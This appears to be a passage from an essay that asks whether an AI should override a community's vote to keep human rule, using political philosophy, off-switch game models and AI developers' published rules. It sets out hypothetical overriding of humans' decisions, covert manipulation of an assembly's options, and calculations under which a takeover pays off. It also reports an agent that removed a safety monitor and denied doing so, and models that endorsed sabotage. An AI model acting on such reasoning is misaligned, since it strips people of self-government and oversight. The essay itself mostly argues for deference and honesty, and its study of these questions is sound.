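Liberals can also resist Pettit's conclusion. In *Domination and Freedom*, Boccacci (2023) argues that a kind master reduces the value of the slave's freedom but not its amount. If this is right, the AI could at least try to weigh that loss against better health. The result would presumably depend on how much Clara values governing herself.

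### Acceptance that power has produced

Bernard Williams, who imagined the benevolent aliens, argued in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that a state must offer some justification of its power to everyone it rules. He starts from the principle that might doesn't make right. Politics is supposed to replace a situation in which some people terrorize others, so a state that coerces people and tells them they would be wrong to fight back must give them a reason other than its own power.

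An AI that took over could offer people more than most conquerors could, such as better clinics and safer streets. But under what Williams calls the critical theory principle, people's acceptance of a justification for power doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. If the AI ran the schools and the news, and Clara's children were grateful for the takeover twenty years later, their gratitude would not make it legitimate.

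This principle makes the origin of an attitude matter, so it could also be used against the 550. Suppose they are proud of human rule because the assembly spent decades writing patriotic schoolbooks. Their support for the assembly would then come from the assembly's own power and would not help justify that power. The principle would not discount pride that came from evolution or a grandmother.

Even so, discounting their support for the assembly would not give the AI a right to replace it. The critical theory principle discounts only acceptance, so it doesn't apply to a refusal of AI rule. The AI would still owe the 550 a justification that didn't rely on its power over them.

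Williams admitted it is hard to say when power has "produced" someone's acceptance. Every government educates children, and few people would say this invalidates all the opinions those children later hold. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, also argues that the principle is in tension with Williams's attempt to derive political standards from politics itself. But without some such principle, an AI could justify any takeover by making people approve of it afterwards.

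### Judging one's own case

The investigators in the community are competent and honest. In practice, someone has to decide whether a wish has been debunked, and the AI or the company that built it may gain power if the answer is yes. Courts usually don't let people judge their own cases, because even honest people tend to find the evidence for their own side convincing.

Even an AI without greed or ambition could be biased. If its goal is to produce 100 units and the 550 are in the way, that goal gives it a reason to conclude that their wish doesn't count. Training could create a similar bias if the company rewarded explanations that led to more use of its product.

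Suppose there is a 30% chance that pride fully explains the wish for human rule. If a disinterested panel would report that it does 80% of the time when this is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the panel's report should raise the probability to about 63%. If an AI with something to gain would report the same thing 95% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, the AI's report should raise the probability only to about 34%. Even if the AI were much more intelligent than the panel, its report would still be very weak evidence, because it would probably have said the same thing if the claim were false.

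The 550 are judging their own case too, since they are voting to keep power for people like themselves, and nobody who has to live in the community is fully neutral. But each of them gets one vote, as Omar does. Letting someone cancel other people's votes by declaring their wish debunked gives an interested party much more power than a single vote does.

The community could make the declaration less dangerous by limiting its consequences. A panel independent of the AI and its maker could publish its evidence and let the 550 respond and call their own experts. The panel would also have to say beforehand what would count against its explanation, so that it couldn't dismiss every objection from Clara as more pride. If it still found that pride explained the wish, the community would hold another vote. A false finding would then waste some time and embarrass the community, but the community would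 keep its government.

### Open and covert override

If the AI took over openly, people could protest, sue, refuse to cooperate or try to switch it off. Under a covert override, they wouldn't know there was anything to resist. The AI might, for instance, draft three budgets for the assembly that differ only in trivial ways and describe any others as unworkable.

The case for a covert override is better than it first appears. Nobody goes to jail, and the AI doesn't have to humiliate the 550 by telling them that their votes no longer count. If Turner is right that paternalism mainly harms people's social status, secrecy would prevent much of that harm. Kolodny's view seems to imply something similar, because on Pettit's reading, people are subordinate only if someone registers the difference in power. The 550 would keep their pride, and the community would get close to 100 units.

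But the covert version does worse on each of the four accounts of legitimate authority. Estlund requires a justification that qualified people could accept, and an AI that hides its rule can hardly offer them one. Raz says that authorities "must be knowable," since people can't reliably follow an authority they can't identify. Pettit counts deception, manipulation and control of the agenda as interference, and he thinks people can be dominated without knowing it. Williams requires rulers to justify their power to the people they rule, but the AI would be pretending to have no power.

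Deceiving Clara would be wrong for another reason. Arneson describes someone who exaggerates the dangers of smoking to get Sally to quit. Sally has her own view of how much her health matters compared with her other aims, and the liar replaces it with his. She can't argue with him, because she doesn't know he has done it. Clara could campaign against an AI that had openly seized power, but under a covert override she would probably leave the assembly thinking she had won.

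Secrecy would also make the AI's mistakes harder to correct. If it misjudged what people wanted from their clinics, the assembly's votes would no longer reveal the error, because the AI would have shaped those votes. If the community discovered the deception after ten years, nobody could be sure which decisions the community had made for itself.

Some cases will be borderline, because any adviser has to choose what to mention first. A useful test is whether the advice would still work if the AI explained how it had chosen it. The advice would easily pass if the AI said it had put the cheapest budget first because most of the group asked about cost, but it would fail if the AI said it had left out the budget they would have preferred.

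## The welfare costs of deferring and of overriding

Even an override that wronged nobody could leave the community worse off, and so could leaving humans in charge.

If the AI defers to the 550, the community loses 20 of a possible 100 units of welfare a year. Some of that loss is permanent, such as a death from a tumor the AI would have caught.

Overriding the 550 has costs that the figure of 100 units leaves out:

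- If governing themselves matters to the 550, they lose it, and better clinics don't give it back.
- People get out of practice. After twenty years of AI rule, few adults would know how to draw up a budget, so the community would struggle if the AI broke down.
- Some of the 550 would resist, and strikes or sabotage would eat into the 20 units.
- People who saw the AI ignore a vote might also ignore its warning about contaminated water.
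- People may work less hard at what they still do for themselves. In *Bias-Self-Management and the Role of Autonomy in Motivating*, autonomy raised people's performance even apart from the chance it gave them to pick tasks that suited them.

Economists have measured how much money individuals will give up to make a decision themselves, but self-government is hard to price.

### The price of deciding for oneself

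In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let people choose between two bets. One paid out if they answered a quiz question correctly, and the other if a partner did. Participants also estimated how likely each bet was to pay. They bet on themselves in 64.9% of decisions, whereas people who only wanted money would have done so in 56.4%, going by those estimates. The average participant was willing to sacrifice 8% to 15% of expected earnings for control.

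Overconfidence about the quiz can't explain this gap, because overconfident people had already given themselves high estimates. But it does explain part of a larger gap. A 2012 working-paper version of *The Control Premium* compared the participants with people who want only money and have accurate beliefs. Participants were 20% more likely to choose control, and a taste for control was the only possible explanation for 34% of that difference. So their wish to decide came partly from a mistake about their own abilities and partly from a taste for control. The same may be true of the 550.

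Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used a more elaborate experiment to separate what people gain by making a decision from what they will pay just to hold it:

1. A participant chose between two projects and decided how much effort to put in. More effort made success likelier but cost more.
2. She also named the least effort for which she would let another participant decide instead. If he had chosen at least that much, he took over the decision and paid for the effort.
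3. Later, she saw two lotteries. One had the same payoffs as keeping the decision, and the other had the same payoffs as handing it over at the minimum she had named. She stated the smallest certain payment she would accept in place of each.

At her minimum, keeping the decision and handing it over should have seemed equally good to her. If she then valued the lottery that matched handing it over more than the one that matched keeping it, she had been giving up money for control.

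*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter, 2020) gives an example in which keeping the decision offers a 60% chance of 144 points and a 40% chance of 64, an average of 112. Handing it over on the minimum terms the person would accept offers a 40% chance of 140 points and a 60% chance of 100, an average of 116. Someone who doesn't mind risk would be giving up 4 points, or about 3.6% of 112, to stay in charge.

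Real participants paid much more, with an average premium of 16.7% in the original experiment and 17.0% when Buffat and colleagues repeated it with 60 decision makers. In both experiments, the premium was unrelated to a measure of illusion of control, so that bias probably doesn't explain it. This doesn't prove that people value control for its own sake, since a stubborn habit of keeping decisions for oneself could produce the same numbers.

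### Why the price may not transfer to humanity

If people require a 17% premium to give up human rule, and human rule is worth 80 units, they would accept any alternative worth more than about 94. The AI offers 100, so the community should accept.

But the premium varies a lot. Buffat and colleagues also had 30 pairs of people make the decisions jointly. In 21 pairs, both members were content with how they worked together, and the premium was 8.6%. In the other nine, at least one member had felt excluded or had given up, and the premium was 38.7%. At that premium, the AI would have to offer about 111 units. A community split 550 to 350 seems more like the unhappy pairs, but nine pairs is a tiny sample, and the conflict may not have caused the high premium.

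A bigger problem is that whoever paid for control in these experiments got it, whereas each of the 550 gets only one vote in 1,000, and a share in humanity's control would be one in billions. Someone who would pay 17% to make her own choice might pay nothing for so small a share. But a laboratory decision is over in minutes, and participants in the repeat experiment earned only about €25 each, while an AI might govern forever. People might pay far more to avoid that. They might also feel differently about giving up control to a well-meaning AI than to another participant with his own interests. Clara's choice of human rule also takes some benefits away from Omar.

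People may need only a little control to be satisfied. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites research in which people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did unless they could slightly influence the result. A community might similarly accept a lot of AI help if it had modest but real influence.

### When an AI gains by asking

The AI therefore has to act without knowing what authorship is worth. Suppose losing authorship would do the community 40 units of harm a year if the wish is a real value, and none if it is a product of bias. An override also brings 20 units of benefit a year, so its net effect is either −20 or +20. Let p be the probability that the wish is a real value. The AI can't infer p from people's behaviour, but suppose its best estimate is 40%.

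*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI that wants what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The AI has a plan, and it can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) emphasizes that the model applies whenever an AI could defer to a human, even without a literal switch.

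If people know whether their wish is a real value and answer accordingly, the AI's options are:

| The AI's choice | If the wish is bias (60%) | If the wish is a real value (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over | +20 | −20 | +4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, and accept the answer | +20 | 0 | +12 |

Asking is best because people approve the plan when it is good and block it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally for a perfectly rational human. If U is the plan's value and E is an average over the possibilities, asking is worth E[max(U, 0)]. That is never less than max(E[U], 0), the value of the better of acting without asking and dropping the plan. The same reasoning shows that free information can't hurt anyone who uses it sensibly.

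### How human error weakens the result

Now suppose people answer correctly only with probability q. Asking is then worth 0.6 × 20q − 0.4 × 20(1 − q), or 20q − 8. If people are right 90% of the time, asking is worth 10 units, compared with 4 for taking over. If they are right 60% of the time, the two options are worth the same, and if they are right less often than that, the AI does better by taking over. The AI's own best guess is also right 60% of the time, so in this example it should ask only if people are more likely to be right than it is.

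Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has a clear objective and the toddler has little idea how well it is driving.

When the AI's uncertainty follows a bell curve, they derive a formula for the advantage of asking over the AI's next best option:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

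Here μ is the AI's best estimate of the plan's value, and σ² is the variance of that estimate. E[π′] measures how much more likely the human is to approve a plan as it gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human will overrule the AI's best guess. If the human's answer doesn't depend on how good the plan is, E[π′] is zero and the AI gains nothing by asking.

A debunking explanation could therefore cause harm without showing that the wish is worthless. If the AI concludes that pride would make the 550 refuse whatever the truth was, asking is worth nothing to it and taking over is worth 4. But asking isn't necessarily worthless if pride is part of what they value, because a proud refusal then accurately reflects their values.

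Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI becomes less useful when it is extremely unsure of itself, especially if it has many options to choose from. Designers may therefore not be able to solve the problem by making the AI that uncertain.

The AI may also know things that people don't, and people may know things that the AI doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI can always defer to a rational human who is fully informed, but has no incentive to defer if it observes everything the human observes. Clara presumably knows better than the AI how much governing means to her. If the AI could learn that from a brain scan, it would have no reason to ask her under this model.

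The human might still want the AI to ask. In the original game, a plan is worth the same whether the human approves it or the AI carries it out without asking. That is fine for a plan to fetch coffee, but human approval is what matters to someone who wants humans to author the future. The model treats asking only as a way to gather information, so it leaves out the disputed value of human authorship.

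### When the AI has the wrong model of people

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers what a human wants from a series of orders, then does what would best satisfy those wants. If the human sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model of her is accurate, this robot can serve her better than one that simply obeys. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is the best one available, and it gains most by disobeying the least rational people.

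This result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about, so it is a weaker argument for overriding the 550 than it seems. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than a blindly obedient one.

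Suppose an AI records only the benefits of each arrangement, not who decides, and the possible arrangements yield 60, 80 or 100 units. If people like benefits, 100 is best, and if they dislike benefits, 60 is best. Neither attitude makes 80 best, so the AI could not explain why people vote for it, however often they do.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect this. The robot first obeys several orders, ten in their simulation, then checks whether it would have followed each one had it been the first order it received. If its model is good, a robot of the type they recommend should nearly always pass this check. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it goes back to obeying. Similarly, an AI that can't make sense of 550 votes should look for a fault in its model before it blames the voters.

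### People who can't compare the options

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model an AI that learns what a person wants from examples of their choices. In 1,000 simulated cases, an AI that used only its single best estimate never deferred to the human, while versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. They also prove that if asking carries any penalty, an AI that is certain of what people want will never ask, even if people are perfectly rational.

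A follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), considers people who have several aims and no settled way to trade them off. Clara might be unable to say whether self-government with 80 units is better or worse than AI rule with 100. If a ballot forces her to choose, she may vote one way this year and the other next year. The AI will mistake the change for an error and have less reason to defer to her.

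The remedy is to let people say that they can't compare the options, and to have the AI learn several separate scales of value. Several scales are harder to estimate than one, so Benavoli and colleagues expect the AI to be less certain and to defer more often. This keeps Clara from looking irrational but doesn't help her decide, and the community still loses the 20 units if humans stay in charge by default.

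The follow-up also gives obeying a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the AI's other tasks. Designers could give a community's refusal of AI rule the same priority. The value of p would then be irrelevant, because no gain, not even preventing a plague, could justify an override.

### Taking over now or waiting a year

If designers do weigh the two sides, an override is worth 20 − 40p units in a single year. This value is positive when p is below 0.5, so an AI that estimates p at 0.4 should apparently take over.

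The answer changes if the AI can wait and learn more. Suppose the decision matters for ten years, nobody can reverse an override, and waiting a year would reveal whether the wish is a real value.

- If the AI takes over now, the expected gain is 10 × (20 − 40p) = 200 − 400p.
- If the AI waits, it gains nothing in the first year. It then takes over for nine years if the wish was bias, and leaves humans in charge if the wish is a real value. The expected gain is 9 × 20 × (1 − p) = 180 − 180p.

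Waiting is better when 180 − 180p > 200 − 400p, which simplifies to p > 1/11, or about 9%. When p is 40%, taking over now is worth 40 units and waiting is worth 108. The threshold is low because a needless wait loses 20 units once, while a mistaken takeover loses a net 20 units every year for ten years.

The threshold depends on the assumptions, as this table shows. Each row changes one of them.

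| Change | Waiting wins when p is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 9% |
| The year has only a 50% chance of revealing the truth | 15% |
| The year has only a 10% chance of revealing the truth | 34% |
| Finding out takes five years | 33% |
| The decision matters for 100 years | 1% |
| A real value is worth 25 units a year, not 40 | 29% |
| Resistance and lost skill reduce the gain from AI rule to 15 units a year | 6% |
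| An epidemic is coming, and AI rule would gain 100 units in the first year | 45% |

(If the wait reveals nothing, the AI is assumed to act on its original estimate of p.)

The case for acting quickly is strongest in the epidemic, although the AI could offer to fight it without taking over anything else. Patience is easiest to justify in the 100-year row, and a decision about humanity's whole future would presumably matter for much longer than a century.

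If the community could reverse an override, the AI could govern for a trial year and hand back power if the wish turned out to be a real value. The trial would beat waiting whenever p was below 0.5, as in the one-year case. But handing back power may reduce welfare once people are out of practice at governing. If it reduced welfare by 60 units, the trial would beat waiting only when p was below 0.2.

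How much authorship is worth matters as much as the probability that the wish for it is a real value. If losing authorship lowers welfare by less than 20 units a year, the AI should take over even if it is certain that the wish is a real value. The laboratory premium of 17% would put the loss at only 13.6 units, which is one reason to be careful about the source of the estimate.

The argument for waiting also depends on what p means. It applies when the AI doesn't know what the wish is worth, not when it knows that the wish is a mixture. Suppose the investigators already know that 40% of the wish is real value and the rest is bias. Losing the wish would then certainly reduce welfare by 16 units a year, overriding it would gain 20, and waiting would reveal nothing.

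### What each target risks

With the original numbers, mistakenly leaving humans in charge and mistakenly taking over each reduce welfare by 20 units a year. The four targets differ mainly in which mistake they risk and how easily the community can correct it. The table assumes the filter removes the wish and that the AI predicts people would give it up if they were wiser. Otherwise, the filtered-preference and idealized-value targets would also leave humans in charge.

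| Target | Forgone benefit | Cost of error | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual-preference | 20 units a year while the majority wants human rule | 20 units a year if the wish is only bias | Easy, because people vote again every year, though they can't recover past losses |
| Filtered-preference | None | 20 units a year if the filter removed a real value | Hard once the AI has power |
| Endorsed-preference | 20 units for a year of asking, then 20 a year if people stand by the wish | 20 units a year if people misjudge what they value or the AI talks them into an answer | Easy while humans govern, and afterwards dependent on the terms of the handover |
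| Idealized-value | None | 20 units a year if the prediction is wrong | Hard, and people's later contentment may hide the error |

The endorsed-preference target is the closest to the strategy of waiting, because humans stay in charge while the community finds out more.

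## What AI developers' written rules tell current models to do

Nobody has built an AI like the one in the community of 1,000, but developers already publish rules for how their models should treat people who seem to be choosing badly. Anthropic trains its Claude models with the help of a constitution. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, call it the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which it reorganized in October 2026. Microsoft AI published a draft of its own rules, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, in September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft is 37 pages long and will guide models from 2027.

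### Warning people, then doing as they ask

Askell and colleagues tell Claude to respect a user's "right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview." In their example, a programmer asks Claude to fix a bug in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns, but should then try to fix the bug the programmer's way.

Claude should also care about people's long-term flourishing, "without being paternalistic or dishonest." Concern for flourishing could lead a model to overrule a person's bad choice, and the warning against paternalism guards against that. The warning against dishonesty limits how Claude may influence people. Claude may argue with the programmer, but it may not exaggerate the danger of his method to persuade him.

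OpenAI built its new Model Spec around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the other four are minimizing harm, being honest, supporting people's agency and acting with care. OpenAI explains in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that more capable models have to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. This creates a risk, because a model that looks beyond people's instructions may also disregard what they want.

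OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants, or what future society should choose." The model, which the Spec now calls GPT, should consider how a person might respond to new information or more time to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, GPT can point out that they may regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made."

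That comes close to directly rejecting the idealized-value target. However, Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The email example seems to be one of the obvious ones, since its writer will probably agree tomorrow that waiting was wise, whereas Clara has already thought about human rule and still wants it.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that GPT should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a side, and that it shouldn't guess which side people want to hear. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) also warned against "steering users with an agenda."

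These rules cover flattery and deliberate persuasion, but an AI can also steer people by how it helps them reflect. Suppose GPT asks Clara whether she has thought about the clinics but never asks Omar whether he has thought about having no say. It would have favored AI rule even if everything it told them was true.

Microsoft's draft code emphasises human control. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes it as a set of behavioural boundaries for the company's own models. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

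### Deferring for safety and deferring out of respect

A model might defer to people for safety, because it could be flawed and they need to be able to correct it. It might also defer out of respect, because the choice is theirs even if they choose badly.

Askell and colleagues say that, for safety reasons, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight over its other ethical principles. They explain that training is far from perfect, so a version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, and people have to be able to find and correct them. Claude should therefore leave oversight intact "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning." They tie this priority to the current period of AI development.

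The instruction about the programmer's bug is based on respect for his right to decide how to fix his own program, even if Claude's method is better.

OpenAI also gives both reasons. Mowshowitz reports that a new section of the Spec tells GPT to support oversight, correction and shutdown, which is deference for safety. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI wrote that it does not want models to pursue humanity's benefit on their own because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom." It added that training models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." This is partly a doubt about a company's right to rule, and making the models more reliable would not remove it.

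For now, the two reasons mostly support the same behaviour, but they would support different behaviour if people knew that a model was reliable. Suppose the community's AI is flawed with probability e, a flawed AI would reduce the community's 80 units to nothing, and human authorship has no value of its own. A takeover then gains 20 units with probability 1 − e and loses 80 with probability e. Deferring is better only if 80e > 20(1 − e), which means e > 20%.

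If the damage were permanent, deferring would make sense at a much lower e. But as e approaches zero, the safety case for deferring disappears, while the community still gives up 20 units a year.

Taking respect into account gives a different result. If losing authorship harms the community by more than the 20 units it gains, even a takeover by a flawless AI leaves it worse off. Someone who thinks the vote simply binds the AI doesn't need this calculation.

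People have to know that an AI is reliable before they can set aside the safety reason for keeping control of it. A sound AI and a subtly flawed one might both be confident that they are sound, so people who can't tell them apart have the same reason to keep control of both.

A reliable AI would presumably be reliable about ethics too, so it would know whether Clara's choice mattered in itself and would leave her alone if it did. But it would then be deferring out of respect, so this doesn't support the safety reason for deferring.

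The two reasons also require different things. Safety requires suitable people to be able to inspect an AI, correct it and stop it. Engineers in a distant office could do all of that while the AI ran every institution in the community. Clara wants people to make the decisions, so the engineers' ability to stop the AI would give her very little of what she wants.

### Clara and Omar under each document

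If the assembly used Claude as an adviser, Claude would presumably tell the 550 about the 20 units and then help them govern. A covert override would be dishonest. An open takeover would probably also violate the priority on oversight, because an AI that takes power despite a vote against it is not letting people correct it.

What Claude owes Omar is less clear. Clara's vote affects his clinics as well as hers, and the phrase "their own life and purview" does not settle whether other people's clinics are within her purview. Askell and colleagues distinguish principals, whose instructions Claude acts on, from other people whose interests it should consider. If the assembly is the principal, Claude should consider Omar's health without taking instructions from him. Claude would have to judge how much weight to give his health, since Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules.

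If people could one day verify Claude's values, the reason for putting oversight first would be gone, and Claude's treatment of the 550 would depend on its ethics. Its ethics might well favor respecting the vote, but the passage about a user's own life doesn't settle how a whole community should be governed.

Anthropic expects Claude to help shape the long-run future. Askell and colleagues hope that Claude and its successors will act "not as a tool but as a collaborative and active participant in civilizational flourishing." Participating in that future is not the same as authoring it, but Askell and colleagues also imagine many copies of Claude doing decades of scientific work in a few years, and doing that much of the work would require Claude to make many decisions.

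None of the four targets fits Claude exactly, because Anthropic wants it to have good values of its own and not just satisfy preferences. In the community, it would behave most like an AI with an endorsed-preference target, since it would explain the costs and then accept the answer.

The Model Spec fits that target more closely. GPT could tell Clara about the 20 units and the pride, help her think about both, and then accept her decision. It could not justify taking over by predicting that a wiser Clara would agree. Mowshowitz also reports a rule against getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, so GPT could not ask another AI system to take over instead.

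OpenAI's chain of command determines whose instructions take priority. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. But Clara and Omar are both users, so this ranking doesn't decide between them. The result could depend on who set up the system. As the developer, the assembly could tell GPT to leave decisions to humans, while a hospital company might give GPT much more to do, and the 550 would then have to stop the company rather than the model.

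If 700 adults voted for AI rule, faithfulness to human intent would seem to require GPT to accept. But OpenAI also wants GPT to strengthen people's ability to choose and act for themselves, and running all their institutions might weaken that ability. Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change. The 700 could perhaps give up GPT's support for their own agency, but it is harder to see how they could give it up for the other 300.

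Microsoft's emphasis on human control suggests that, in the original vote, an AI that could reach 100 units only by going around the assembly should presumably settle for 80. The actual-preference target gives the same result, although a rule about control limits how an AI may act and doesn't determine what it should aim at.

It also leaves open which humans should be in control. Revell describes the draft's purpose as keeping meaningful human control over superintelligence. If the 350 or Microsoft's executives ordered an obedient AI to run the institutions, humans would control the AI, but Clara would still have lost the government she voted for.

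### Whether the origin of a wish matters

Neither Anthropic's passage on autonomy nor OpenAI's passage on what people "really" want makes respect for a person's wishes depend on the reasons behind them. If a programmer insists on his own bug fix out of vanity, Claude should still voice its concerns and then fix the bug his way.

Both companies do care who gave an instruction. OpenAI's list of risks, for example, includes manipulation by third parties. But Clara's vote still comes from her, even if she casts it out of pride.

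Motives can still help a model understand a request. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to consider the deeper motivations behind what people ask for. Someone who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, without necessarily fixing them. Under OpenAI's approach, GPT could raise the finding about pride while helping Clara reflect. Under either approach, her motive doesn't entitle the model to discount what she then decides.

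A debunker could also question the developers' motives. Askell and colleagues say that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success, and the version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published a year before the reorganization listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. Customers presumably dislike products that overrule them, so perhaps the companies respect people's choices largely because it is good for business. That would be a reason to doubt that they would continue if it became unprofitable, but it wouldn't show that the 550 deserve less respect.

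### How closely models follow the rules

Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and that it will report the differences in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model. OpenAI also says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

Constantin reports a serious failure from the week before the new Spec appeared. OpenAI said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. The incident doesn't test the new wording, and it concerned oversight rather than respect for a user's mistaken choice, but it is good reason to think that deference for safety is still necessary.

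Gundlach (2026), in *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, asked several models about AI strategy and the long-run future. They were generally comfortable with humans handing decisions to AI systems if the welfare gains were large enough. They disagreed about how large the gains had to be, and more sharply about human authority. In some cases they accepted digital minds replacing biological humans without the humans' consent. Most rejected bargains with rogue AIs, although some endorsed measures as extreme as sabotage to prevent what they saw as threats from AI.

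The results are tentative because the study took about two weeks and Gundlach designed the test to cost less than $20 to run. The test also measured which futures the models preferred, not whether they followed their developers' rules. A model could prefer 100 units to 80 and still leave the assembly in charge.

Those preferences could still matter. Gundlach points out that models can influence decisions they don't make, through advice, research and recommendations. If all 1,000 adults consulted the same model before voting, even a slight lean towards AI rule could change who governs.
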